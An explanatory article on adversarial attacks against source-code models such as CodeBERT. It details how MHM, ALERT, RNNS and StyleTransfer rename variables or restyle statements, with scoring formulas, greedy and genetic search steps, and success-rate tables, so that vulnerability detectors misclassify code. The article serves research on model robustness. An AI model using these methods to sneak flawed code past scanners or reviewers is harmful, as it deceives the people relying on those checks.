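# Natural adversarial examples for source-code models: renaming and restyling code without changing what it does

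## What is an adversarial example for a model that reads code?

A source-code model is a machine-learning model that classifies, describes, repairs or continues program text. An adversarial example is an input that someone has edited to make such a model give a wrong answer, although the edit should not change the right answer. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers reported in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could change the label a classifier gave it. For programs, a typical edit renames a variable or turns one kind of loop into another. The program runs exactly as before, but the model's answer often changes.

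### Four tasks and five small models

Most of the experiments concern four tasks. Three are defined in *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of benchmarks that later attack studies reuse. In vulnerability detection, the model reads a function and decides whether it contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. In clone detection, it decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. In code summarisation, it writes a short English description of a function. The fourth task, authorship attribution, is to name the programmer who wrote a piece of code. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) introduced the ALERT attack in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* and tested it on this task with 660 Python files by 70 contestants in Google's Code Jam competition.

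Researchers call the model under attack the victim model, and five victims recur. The most common is CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to *CodeBERT* (2020). GraphCodeBERT has the same architecture but also learns from data flow, meaning which variable's value feeds into which. CodeGPT has 124 million parameters and generates code one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. PLBART and CodeT5 each pair a component that reads with one that writes. *Unified Pre-training for Program Understanding and Generation* (Ahmad, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes PLBART as having about 140 million parameters. CodeT5, from *CodeT5* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), has a small version with 60 million parameters and a base version with 220 million, according to *Domain Adaptation for Code Model-based Unit Test Case Generation* (2023).

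These models were small even when they were new. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times as many as CodeBERT. Ahmad and colleagues trained PLBART in eleven and a half days on eight gaming graphics cards. *Syntax Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of automatic code repair, trained CodeT5-small further in 11.3 hours on one laptop's graphics chip. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) still uses CodeBERT, partly because so much ready-made tooling exists for it. But an attack's success against CodeBERT should be reported as a result about a small model from 2020.

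The victim models also differ widely in accuracy before any attack. Each starts as a general model pre-trained on a large body of code, which researchers then fine-tune, or train further, on examples of one task. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, it correctly classified 96.97% of clone-detection pairs and 90.35% of authorship files. Vulnerability detection has the most obvious security stakes, but there CodeBERT answered only 63.76% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

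### The definition, and how code differs from images

Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, set three requirements for an adversarial example x′, made by editing a piece of code x. First, the model f must give the right answer y for the original code and a wrong answer for the edited code, so f(x) = y but f(x′) ≠ y. Second, the edited code must obey the syntax of its language. In C, for example, a name may contain only letters, digits and underscores, so a variable can't be renamed "buffer-2". Third, x′ must produce the same results as x from the same inputs.

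Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, state the last requirement more strictly. If E(i|x) is the output of program x on input i, then E(i|x′) = E(i|x) must hold for every legal input i. Because the program behaves as it did before, any flaw it had is still there, which justifies calling the model's new answer wrong.

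The first requirement fits classification better than summarisation, since a function has many acceptable descriptions and a changed description may still be good. Du and colleagues therefore use BLEU, a score for how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text, and count an attack on a summary as successful when the score falls to 0. That threshold is demanding, but a correct summary in entirely different words could also score 0.

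Images need a different definition because an image is a grid of numbers. A standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates which direction of change in each pixel would raise the model's error, then moves every pixel a small fixed step in that direction. Each step can be too small for a person to see. Program text can't be changed this gradually, because there is no point halfway between the names "buffer" and "queue". Anyone who opens the file can also see the attacker's changes. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) explains that the attack is difficult because a program is discrete and has to keep its meaning. The definition for code therefore allows visible changes but requires the program to behave identically.

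English is also discrete, but "the same meaning" is less precise there, because almost any rewording of a sentence changes its sense a little. Code has a precise meaning that a compiler or interpreter can act on. *NatGen* (2022), a paper about training models to rewrite odd-looking code into normal code, says this precision is what makes meaning-preserving edits possible. Programmers had long used such edits to refactor and optimise code before anyone used them against a model.

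This precision means that most careless edits break the program. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running an attack designed for English, which swaps words for similar words, on C and C++ programs. It changed the victim model's answer for 92.5% of the programs, but only 11.1% of those altered programs were still valid code, so the real success rate was 10.3%. Most of the invalid programs failed to compile. An attack on code therefore has to incorporate the rules of the programming language from the start.

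### What the attacker sees, and how to count successes

A white-box attacker has the victim model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in the input. A black-box attacker can only submit code and see the output. Each submission is called a query, and attacks are usually measured by how many queries they need, since a company that hosts a model may limit the number it accepts. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer. ALERT, like most attacks in this literature, is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success.

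In *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024) divide black-box attacks into those that see the victim model's confidence scores and those that see only its final label. They consider the label-only setting more practical. MHM and ALERT, the two black-box renaming attacks in this section, need the scores, so a scanner that printed only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" would give them very little information to guide their search.

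The main metric in nearly every paper is the attack success rate. The set X contains the code samples that the victim model f classifies correctly and that have at least one variable the attack can rename. The success rate is the fraction of samples x in X for which the attack finds an x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

An attack's success rate is measured only on functions the victim model classified correctly before the attack. The vulnerability test set in the ALERT paper holds 2,732 functions, and CodeBERT classified 63.76% of them correctly, so the rate covers at most about 1,740 functions. A success rate of 50% would then mean roughly 870 newly misclassified functions, on top of the 990 or so that CodeBERT got wrong without an attack. Success rates for different victim models also cover different sets of functions, because the models don't all classify the same functions correctly.

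### Two readers of the same program

The three requirements still allow absurd edits, since renaming a variable to "zzq9" meets them as well as a sensible name would. We can explain what is wrong with "zzq9" only by considering the people who read the code.

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes source code as two channels in one text. The algorithmic channel specifies what the computer will do. The natural-language channel consists mainly of names and comments, which the computer ignores but programmers rely on heavily. In the paper's example, a reader who sees a function accurately named "quicksort" knows at once what it does and can skip tracing it line by line. The two channels also mix. For a computer, "i+1" and "1+i" are equivalent, but programmers strongly favour certain forms, and code in an unusual form is harder to read even when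 its names are good.

Yang and colleagues applied this distinction to adversarial examples. They use "operational semantics" to mean what the code does when it runs, and "natural semantics" to mean what it conveys to a human reader. They argue that an adversarial example should preserve both, because people still review code before it enters a project. They cite earlier research on the Eclipse and Mozilla projects, which found that 21.7% of patches were rejected for bad names or breaches of coding convention. A strange name might mislead the model but then fail human review.

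That argument is strongest when the attacker needs to get code past a reviewer. Someone who only wants to test whether a model depends too much on names can use ugly edits too.

The models depend on names. While preparing a code-search benchmark, in which a model must find the function that matches an English description, Lu and colleagues replaced the function and variable names in Python code with placeholders such as "func" and "arg0". CodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right function always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, dropped from 0.869 to 0.507. The renaming wasn't meant as an attack, and some drop is reasonable, because good names help both models and people match code with English. Still, the drop shows how much of the model's performance came from names, which have no effect when the program runs.

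### MHM, the random baseline

Researchers usually compare later renaming attacks with MHM, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier of Zhang and colleagues. It is named after a statistical sampling method that physicists devised in the 1950s. MHM starts from a program that the model under attack classifies correctly and repeats one short routine.

MHM lists the names that the program itself defines and picks one at random. It then draws a replacement uniformly at random from a fixed vocabulary, excluding names that the program already defines. It does not favor names similar to the old one, such as "cnt" for "count". Finally, it replaces the old name everywhere to produce a candidate program x′ and sends x′ to the victim.

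The last step is to keep the change or discard it. Let C(x) be the probability that the victim assigns to the right answer for the current version of the program, and C(x′) the same for the candidate. MHM computes

α = (1 − C(x′)) / (1 − C(x))

and keeps the new name with probability α, or with certainty if α is above 1. (The full formula also includes the chances of drawing each name; Zhang and colleagues cancel these by treating the renaming and its reversal as equally likely.) Suppose the victim's confidence in the right answer falls from 0.98 to 0.90. Then α is 0.10/0.02, or 5, and the new name stays. If the confidence rises instead, from 0.90 to 0.95, α is 0.05/0.10, and the name stays half the time. Accepting some bad moves keeps the search from getting stuck with a choice that looked good early on.

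MHM has found an adversarial example when it accepts a change and the victim model's top answer is now wrong. Otherwise it runs another round, up to a set limit. The ALERT paper uses a limit of 100 rounds, after a trial on 5% of the vulnerability test data in which over 95% of the successes came before that point.

Zhang and colleagues tried MHM on C and C++ programs that students had written for 104 programming exercises. The victim had to say which exercise a program solved. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified programs for each of two models, both older in design than CodeBERT. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of them against an LSTM, a network that reads the program as a sequence of tokens, and on 92.1% against ASTNN, which reads the program's syntax tree. ASTNN was the more accurate of the two on unedited code, at 98.2% against 92.9%, so accuracy gave no protection here. (A later review, Chen,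 Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, reports MHM's success rates as 46.4% and 54.7%. Those are the figures for the same two designs after retraining on adversarial examples.)

One successful attack suggests that the models had learned to rely on names. A student's program about primes used the name "sushu", the romanised Chinese for "prime number", and the classification failed when MHM changed it to "maxindex". Zhang and colleagues call such a name a non-robust feature, meaning that it correlates with the right answer in the training data, and so helps the model, but an allowable edit can remove it.

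Yefet and colleagues' DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs) is a white-box attack. It holds the model's weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to a variable's name to choose the replacement that best shifts the model's prediction towards a chosen wrong answer. In their example, renaming "array" to "ttypes" in a sorting function changed the prediction of a model called code2vec from "sort", with a probability of 98.54%, to "contains", with a probability of 99.97%.

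MHM's replacement names are legal but can be very odd. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-line C function that checks whether a buffer is empty, taken from the vulnerability-detection data. A victim model built on CodeBERT classifies the original correctly but misclassifies both edited versions. Each attack renames only the parameter "buffer", which appears in the first line and again in the return line, so the return line is enough to show the change.

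```c
/* Original */
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}

/* Return line after MHM */
    return qmp_async_cmd_handler->offset == 0;

/* Return line after ALERT */
    return queue->offset == 0;
```

All three versions do the same thing when they run. A programmer would pause at the second, because "qmp_async_cmd_handler" sounds like a command handler but here it names a buffer. The name's length may also be part of why it works. CodeBERT splits an unfamiliar name into several pieces, so a long name changes more of the model's input than a short one, and Yang and colleagues note that this alone can shift the output considerably.

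The name "queue" comes from ALERT, which takes its candidates from a language model's predictions of what would fit the surrounding code. "Queue" isn't a perfect synonym for "buffer", since many buffers are not queues, and a careful reviewer might ask for the old name back, but a programmer could have chosen it.

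## How does the ALERT method choose new variable names?

ALERT first builds a list of plausible new names for each variable, without querying the victim model. It then searches these lists, querying the model to find a name, or a combination of names, that changes its answer. The lists largely determine how natural the edited code can look.

### Building a list of candidate names

Yang and colleagues generate variable names using masked language modelling, a task used to pre-train CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The training procedure hides some of the tokens in a text and adjusts the model until it predicts them well from the text on both sides. A model trained this way on code can fill a gap in a function with something plausible.

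Both models split an unfamiliar name into pieces called sub-tokens. For example, they split "index2dict" into "index", "2" and "dict". For each piece, the model returns a ranked list of pieces that would fit the same position. ALERT takes the top few from each list and joins them into new names. If "list" ranks high as a replacement for "dict", one new name could be "index2list". ALERT makes 60 such names for each place where the variable occurs.

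A name can fit the context and still mean something else. In the line "return buffer->offset == 0", the names "file" and "string" would fit about as well as "queue" does. So ALERT also checks how close each new name is to the old one. The pre-trained model represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which depends on the surrounding code as well as on the token itself. ALERT puts the new name into the code, takes the vectors of its pieces and joins them end to end into one long vector v. It does the same with the old name to get u, and then calculates their cosine similarity:

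cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. ALERT keeps the 30 names with the highest values and drops the other 30.

ALERT repeats this for every occurrence of the variable and merges the lists, so a variable that occurs four times could have up to 120 candidates before ALERT removes duplicates. The same filter also removes keywords, such as "while", and any other names the programming language doesn't allow.

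Because each new piece replaces one old piece, the candidates tend to be about as long as the original. ALERT therefore does not use the very long names that may help MHM. In *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) found that for clone detection on CodeBERT, ALERT's replacements differed from the old names by 1.32 characters on average, and MHM's by 6.34.

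Still, many of the candidates are worse than "queue". The guide to the paper's code repository, *attack pretrain models of code*, includes excerpts from two attack logs. In the first, a successful attack on the vulnerability detector, ALERT renamed "p" to "php" and "extradata" to "extadata", which a reviewer would take for a typo. The second log comes from MHM-NS, a version of MHM that draws its names from ALERT's lists. It sensibly replaced "oggstream" with "oggfile", but it also turned "bitexact" into "bitepexacting" and "vendor" into "vsoice". This is probably because the model predicts the pieces of a name separately, so each piece may fit its position without the pieces forming a word together. Four programmers still rated ALERT's examples as natural overall, but Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluate-and-Purify* that over 80% of the examples from ALERT and similar renaming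 attacks are detectable.

### Which variables ALERT may rename

ALERT renames only local variables, those that the snippet defines and initialises. It finds them with tree-sitter, a tool that builds parsers for many languages. The 2022 version of ALERT handles C, Python and Java. In the buffer example, ALERT can rename the parameter "buffer" but not "offset", which is a field of a data structure defined outside the function. Renaming "offset" only here would break the program. ALERT also skips any variable that shares its name with such a field, presumably because it could otherwise replace the wrong one.

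ALERT also leaves the function's own name unchanged. The original MHM, by Zhang and colleagues, could rename both variables and functions defined in the program.

The new name also must not already occur anywhere in the code. If a function uses both "buffer" and "queue", renaming "buffer" to "queue" would merge the two variables and could change what the function computes.

### Ranking the variables by importance

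If a function has ten variables and each can keep its name or take one of 30 others, there are 31 to the power of 10 possible versions, or about 800 trillion. ALERT can't query the victim model on all of them, so it starts with the variables whose names seem to affect the model's answer most.

It measures this with an importance score. Let c be the original code, y the right answer and M(c)[y] the victim's confidence in y. For a variable name at position i, ALERT replaces that one occurrence with a marker that means "unknown word" and calls the result c*(i). The score is the drop in confidence:

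IS(i) = M(c)[y] − M(c*(i))[y]

If the confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the score is 0.05. A positive score means that the name at this position helps the victim reach the right answer. A renaming attack has to change every occurrence of a variable, so ALERT adds up the scores:

OIS(var) = the sum of IS(i) over all positions i where var occurs

OIS stands for "overall importance score", the sum of a variable's scores at each position where it occurs. A variable with scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 has an OIS of 0.10, so ALERT would try it before a variable that occurs once with a score of 0.08.

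Yang and colleagues compare the total to the gradient in a white-box attack, since both indicate where a change would move the victim model's output most. An attacker can compute the total from confidence scores alone, with about one query per occurrence. The total is only an estimate, because ALERT hides one occurrence at a time and leaves the name in place everywhere else in the function. Changing all the occurrences together may have a different effect from the sum.

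### The greedy search

ALERT first tries a greedy search, which takes the option that looks best at each step and never goes back. It starts with the variable with the highest total. It substitutes each name on that variable's list in turn and sends the resulting code to the victim. If the victim's answer changes, the attack has succeeded and stops. If no name changes the answer, ALERT keeps the version that leaves the victim least confident in the right answer and moves on to the next variable. The search ends once ALERT has gone through all the variables.

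Du and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the number of queries is the number of variables multiplied by the number of candidates for each. Ten variables with 30 candidates each would take 300 queries, plus those for the importance scores. Starting with the important variables usually avoids many of these queries. It should also leave more of the original names in place, because the attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

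The log with "extadata" records a short run. The victim's confidence in the right answer started at 0.599. Renaming "p" to "php" lowered it to 0.502, and renaming "extradata" lowered it to 0.479, below the 0.5 threshold at which a yes-or-no answer flips. The attack took 148 queries.

MHM-NS also succeeded on this function, but it took 713 queries and 26 rounds. It lowered the victim's confidence to 0.544 in round 8, but by round 13 the confidence was back at 0.597, close to its starting value, because MHM's sampling rule accepts some changes that raise it. The authors picked this function as an illustration, so the ratio between the two attacks' query counts may not be typical. The victim was only about 60% confident on the original code, which made the function an easy target for both attacks.

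### The genetic search

A greedy search can miss names that work only in combination, because it fixes the name of one variable before testing names for the next. If the greedy search fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which keeps several partial solutions, combines and varies them, and discards the weaker ones.

Each solution, called a chromosome, is a list that pairs every variable with its new name. For example, (a: x, b: b) renames a to x and leaves b unchanged. The population contains as many chromosomes as the function has variables to rename. To build the first population, ALERT gives each chromosome the greedy search's choice for one variable and leaves the others unchanged.

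In every round, ALERT creates 64 new chromosomes, or children, in one of two ways:

- **Crossover**, with a probability of 0.7, cuts two chromosomes at the same random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. Cutting (a: x, b: y, c: c) and (a: x, b: b, c: z) after the second pair gives (a: x, b: y, c: z).
- **Mutation**, with a probability of 0.3, picks one variable in one chromosome at random and gives it a random name from its list.

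The fitness of a chromosome is the total drop in the victim's confidence. If T is the original code and T′ the code after the renaming, then

fitness = M(T)[y] − M(T′)[y]

After each round, ALERT adds the children to the existing population and keeps only the fittest, so that the population stays the same size. It runs for at most ten rounds or five times as many rounds as there are variables, whichever is larger. A function with ten variables could go through 50 rounds and 3,200 children. If each child requires a query, that is more than ten times as many queries as the greedy search uses.

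This can succeed where the greedy search fails. For example, suppose a function has a real flaw and two variables, "buf" and "len". ALERT lists "data" and "queue" as substitutes for "buf", and "size" and "num" for "len". The table gives made-up values for the victim's confidence in the right answer, "vulnerable", for each combination of names.

| Invented confidence values | Keep "len" | Rename to "size" | Rename to "num" |
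|---|---|---|---|
| Keep "buf" | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Rename to "data" | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Rename to "queue" | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Suppose "buf" has the higher importance score. The greedy search tries "data" (0.62) and "queue" (0.70), and keeps "data". It then tries "size" (0.60) and "num" (0.57) together with "data", and keeps "num". No variables are left and the victim's answer is still right, so the greedy search has failed. It never tried "queue" with "num" because it had already discarded "queue".

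The genetic search starts with two chromosomes. One is (buf: data, len: len), with a fitness of 0.90 − 0.62 = 0.28. The other is (buf: buf, len: num), with a fitness of 0.10. Crossover can combine "data" and "num", but that only reproduces the greedy result, a confidence of 0.57. If mutation picks the chromosome that contains "num" and changes "buf" to "queue", the confidence falls to 0.41 and the victim model's prediction changes to "not vulnerable". Mutation produces about 19 of the 64 children in each round, so with so few names to choose from, the search would probably find this pair in the first round. With ten variables and 30 names for each, finding a successful combination would depend more on luck.

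Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, describe a real function on which ALERT failed. The victim model, built on CodeBERT, classified functions by what they did, and it correctly labelled this one as a sorting routine with 96.52% confidence. Tian and colleagues attribute the failure to ALERT's search getting stuck in a local optimum, where no small step brought any improvement. Their own attack changed the model's label to "palindrome" by renaming "a" to "t" and "n" to "len" and turning the for loops into while loops. ALERT can't make the loop change, so the case doesn't establish that a better search through names alone would have worked.

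### The success rates of 2022

Yang and colleagues tested ALERT on six victim models, which they made by fine-tuning CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT separately on each of three tasks. They used MHM-NS as the baseline and also ran the greedy search alone to see how much the genetic search added.

| Victim and task | MHM-NS | Greedy search only | Full ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
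| CodeBERT, clone detection | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| CodeBERT, authorship attribution | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| GraphCodeBERT, clone detection | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
| GraphCodeBERT, authorship attribution | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

GraphCodeBERT was much more robust than CodeBERT in clone detection but much less robust in the other two tasks.

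About two-thirds of ALERT's average gain over MHM-NS came from the greedy search. The genetic search added between 1 and 6 percentage points for five of the victims and almost 15 for GraphCodeBERT in authorship attribution. That last figure is based on very little data, because the authorship test set has only 132 files. All the authorship percentages in the table are consistent with a total of 109 attacked files, so that gain would amount to 16 files.

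The greedy search alone needed 82.57% fewer queries than MHM-NS, and full ALERT needed 49.62% fewer. The genetic search therefore needed many more queries to achieve its extra successes. It runs only on functions where the greedy search has failed, and it fails on many of them too.

"NS" stands for "natural semantics", and MHM-NS is MHM with its own vocabulary replaced by ALERT's lists. The paper uses it to compare attacks whose examples all look natural. All three columns of the table therefore rely on the same names, and the differences between them come from how each attack searches. The table can't show that natural names mislead a model more often than random names do. This is harder to notice in the paper's summary of the result, which says that ALERT "can outperform the MHM" and leaves out the "NS".

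Zhang, Ma and colleagues later compared ALERT with ordinary MHM, with its random names. Their success rates for ALERT were within three percentage points of the originals for all six victims, which suggests the 2022 measurements were sound. But ordinary MHM did better than ALERT on four of the six. The gap was widest for CodeBERT in authorship attribution, where MHM succeeded on 64.70% of the files and ALERT on 34.98%. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also added CodeT5 and three more tasks, in which the victim had to identify which programming problem a piece of code solved. Of the 18 victims in total, MHM did better on ten and ALERT on eight. Du and colleagues found a much larger advantage for MHM in their own comparison.

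Whether ALERT saves queries also depends on the baseline. In Du and colleagues' experiments, ALERT averaged 1,945.69 queries, compared with 1,613.90 for ordinary MHM. One likely reason is that an attack stops when it succeeds. MHM's random names succeeded more often, while each of ALERT's failures ran through the whole genetic search.

Yang and colleagues found that ALERT renamed a smaller share of the variables than MHM-NS did. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found no such advantage over ordinary MHM. For victim models built on GraphCodeBERT, successful ALERT attacks replaced an average of 6.02 variables, compared with 5.38 for MHM, although ALERT's individual changes were smaller.

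### Where the names come from

ALERT gets its candidate names from the same pre-trained model that the victim's developers fine-tuned, such as CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT. The attacker therefore has to know or guess which model the victim started from, although Yang and colleagues call ALERT a black-box attack and its search uses only the victim's answers and confidence scores. They knew the starting models in their experiments because they had fine-tuned the victims themselves from models that anyone can download. A company that sells a vulnerability scanner may not disclose which model it started from.

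Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, call ALERT a "gray-box" attack for this reason. They tested it on five victim models for authorship attribution and compared it with variable renaming by GPT-4, which had no connection to the victim models. ALERT succeeded on 67% to 80% of the samples, and the GPT-4 method on 18% to 25%. Dipongkor and colleagues attribute ALERT's higher success rate to the combination of its access to the base model and its ranking of the variables.

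It is hard to tell how much of that lead the base model explains. GPT-4 rewrote each sample according to a fixed prompt, whereas ALERT tried many names and used the victim model's confidence to choose among them. An attack that gets hundreds of attempts should beat one that gets very few, wherever its names come from. A fairer test would run ALERT's search twice against the same victim, once with names from the victim's own base model and once with names from an unrelated one.

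They also couldn't use ALERT on two larger victim models, DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and Code Llama (7 billion), because neither learned masked language modelling in pre-training. ALERT uses that ability to get a ranked list of replacements for each piece of a name. Both models learned mainly to predict the next token, as most current large language models do, so ALERT in its original form doesn't work on those either.

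ALERT's search doesn't require the candidate names to come from a model related to the victim model. An attacker could generate them with CodeBERT, or collect them by hand, and leave the rest of ALERT unchanged. Dipongkor and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ALERT can't generalise to models with other pre-training objectives. Du and colleagues ran ALERT on CodeGPT, which also learned by next-token prediction, so the candidate names must have come from another model.

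Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose an attack called RNNS that doesn't use the victim's base model to choose names. They argue that ALERT's pool of names is small and lacks variety, which limits its success rate. RNNS instead collects real variable names from public code and turns them into vectors with a separate encoder, trained independently of the victims. It calculates how the vector changed between the best replacements so far, moves further in that direction and tries the 60 nearest names. Every candidate must also stay close to the original name in meaning and length. RNNS had a higher success rate than ALERT on all 18 victims, for example 46.50% against 28.67% for CodeBERT in clone detection. Because RNNS changed both the names and the search, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more, but it does show that an attack can do well without the victim's base model.

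*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) follows ALERT in drawing new names from a prepared vocabulary. It compares the names using FastText, a general tool for turning words into vectors, and replaces ALERT's greedy and genetic searches with particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move through the search space and share the best result found so far.

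## How do StyleTransfer edits change the form of code?

StyleTransfer mostly changes statements rather than names, for example by turning a for loop into a while loop. ALERT can rename the loop's counter but can't change the loop itself. Du and colleagues assembled StyleTransfer for their 2023 comparison of attacks. They could run four published renaming attacks directly, including MHM and ALERT. The attacks in four other papers changed whole statements, and because their edits overlapped a good deal, they merged the common ones into a single attack with eight edits.

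### Where the edits come from

The four papers used their edits for different purposes. In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested whether three models that predict the name of a Java method from its body give the same answer for programs that look different but behave the same. In one case they renamed a parameter from "other" to "var0", and code2vec's prediction changed from "compareTo" to "getCount". They count how often an edit changes the prediction, and state that they do not generate adversarial examples. Their count includes changes from one wrong name to another, which an attack success rate would ignore.

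In *A Search-Based Testing Framework for Deep Neural Networks of Source Code Embedding*, Vahdat Pour, Li and colleagues (2021) used the edits to generate software tests. They took ten common refactoring operations for Java and used an evolutionary search to find versions of the code likely to mislead code2vec, CodeBERT and a related model, code2seq. They then retrained the models on edited code.

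In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020), Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues mainly wanted to train models to withstand such edits. They defined an attacker who may apply k edits in a row, and trained models against the worst single edits (k = 1) they could find. Du and colleagues list the 2022 version of this work as AVERLOC.

*RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies authorship attribution, where "style" has its most literal meaning. It lists 23 attributes of a programmer's style in C, C++ and Java, such as whether the programmer prefers `for` or `while` loops. An attacker can change these attributes to imitate another programmer or to hide the real author, and *RoPGen* trains models to resist both attacks. The list excludes indentation and other layout because any formatting tool can change it.

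None of these papers lists all eight of StyleTransfer's edits. The closest match is *JavaTransformer*, a tool from Rabin's public code, which offers the same eight edits plus variable renaming. Du and colleagues don't say whether they used it, so the details of their edits may differ, but its source code shows what such edits can look like.

### The eight edits

The examples below follow the rules in JavaTransformer's source code. Five of the edits rewrite existing code and three insert new code.

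| Edit | Kind | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap for and while loops | Rewrite | `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { sum += a[i]; }` | `{ int i = 0; while (i < n) { sum += a[i]; i++; } }` |
| Exchange independent statements | Rewrite | `low = 0; high = n;` | `high = n; low = 0;` |
| Reorder a binary condition | Rewrite | `if (count > 0)` | `if (0 < count)` |
| Turn switch into if | Rewrite | `switch (k) { case 1: start(); break; default: stop(); }` | `if (k == 1) { start(); } else { stop(); }` |
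| Flip a boolean | Rewrite | `boolean found = false; if (found) { stop(); }` | `boolean found = true; if (!(found)) { stop(); }` |
| Add a log statement | Insertion | `sum += x;` | `System.out.println("log"); sum += x;` |
| Add a try-catch block | Insertion | `save(x);` | `try { save(x); } catch (Exception ex) { ex.printStackTrace(); }` |
| Add dead code | Insertion | `sum += x;` | `if (false) { temp = 1; } sum += x;` |

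A reader could mistake most of the rewrites for another programmer's habits. Some programmers write an if where others would write a switch, and few would notice that two unrelated assignments had been swapped. But some rewrites are a little odd. When JavaTransformer converts a for loop to a while loop, it puts an extra pair of braces around the result to keep the counter `i` local. When it converts a while loop to a for loop, it turns `while (ready)` into `for (; ready; )`, which is legal but unusual.

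The boolean flip reverses a variable's starting value, then "propagates" the change by reversing every later use of the variable, so the program still behaves the same. The variable keeps its old name, however, so "found" is now true until the program finds something, and a programmer who trusts the name will misread the code.

Insertions are easier to spot because they add code with no clear purpose. A reviewer might take a log line for leftover debugging and a try-catch block for caution, but would probably ask why someone had written `if (false)`. JavaTransformer's dead code also assigns a value to "temp" without declaring it, so the edited method won't compile unless a variable of that name already exists. Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoid this by declaring a new variable inside the dead block. Rabin and colleagues make a milder insertion, a string variable that the method never uses.

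The edits also differ in how often they apply. Turning a switch into an if works only in methods that contain a switch, while JavaTransformer can insert a log line or dead code into almost any method. It adds a try-catch block only if the method calls another method and has no try block yet. It swaps two statements only if they contain no method calls and share no names with each other or with any statement between them.

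### Four edits to one function

This ten-line Java function counts the even numbers in a list:

```java
static int countEven(int[] values) {
    int count = 0;
    int limit = values.length;
    for (int i = 0; i < limit; i++) {
        if (values[i] % 2 == 0) {
            count++;
        }
    }
    return count;
}
```

Suppose an attacker exchanges the two declarations at the top, turns the for loop into a while loop, reorders the loop's condition and adds dead code of the kind that Ramakrishnan and colleagues use. The function still returns the same count for every list:

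```java
static int countEven(int[] values) {
    if (false) { int spare = 0; }
    int limit = values.length;
    int count = 0;
    {
        int i = 0;
        while (limit > i) {
            if (values[i] % 2 == 0) {
                count++;
            }
            i++;
        }
    }
    return count;
}
```

The next table shows the edits one at a time. Each name, number, keyword, operator and punctuation mark counts as one token, although models such as CodeBERT split some names further. The syntax tree is a diagram of how the parts of a program nest. A loop, for example, is a node with its condition and body as branches.

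| Edit | Tokens afterwards | Change in the tokens | Change in the syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | None | None |
| Exchange the declarations | 58 | The same tokens in a different order | Two branches trade places |
| Turn for into while | 60 | "while" replaces "for", `i++` moves to the end of the loop, and two braces appear | A block and a while node replace the for node, and the if statement moves one level deeper |
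| Reorder the condition | 60 | ">" replaces "<", and "i" and "limit" trade places | The comparison node changes its operator and swaps its two branches |
| Add dead code | 71 | Eleven new tokens | One new branch |

How much these changes affect a model depends on its input. CodeBERT takes the tokens in order. Code2vec and code2seq take paths through the syntax tree, such as the path from "limit" in the loop's condition up to the loop node and down to "count" in its body. Replacing the loop node changes every path that passes through it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that this is why code2seq gained less from their training than a token-based model did.

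The flow of data barely changes, however. The value of `limit` still comes from `values.length`, and the function still returns `count`. A model that uses these connections should be less sensitive to the edits, and Rabin and colleagues found that a model which encodes data and control dependencies generalised better than the two that use only the syntax tree. Renaming, by contrast, changes the names at the ends of the tree's branches but leaves the tree's shape as it was.

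### Random variants and guided search

StyleTransfer edits a function to produce up to 500 variants and sends them to the victim model. Du and colleagues chose this limit to keep the running time manageable, and they describe no rule for using the model's outputs to choose the next variant. Yang and colleagues designed ALERT to use outputs this way. If a variant sharply lowered the model's confidence, StyleTransfer would move on to another without building on that one.

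Undirected sampling can easily miss rare successes. If one variant in 1,000 would mislead the model and the 500 variants are independent random draws, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. If only one in 10,000 would work, the chance falls to about 5%. An attack could therefore fail on most functions even if every function had a variant that would work. This may partly explain StyleTransfer's average success rate of 12.12%, the lowest of the five attacks that Du and colleagues compared.

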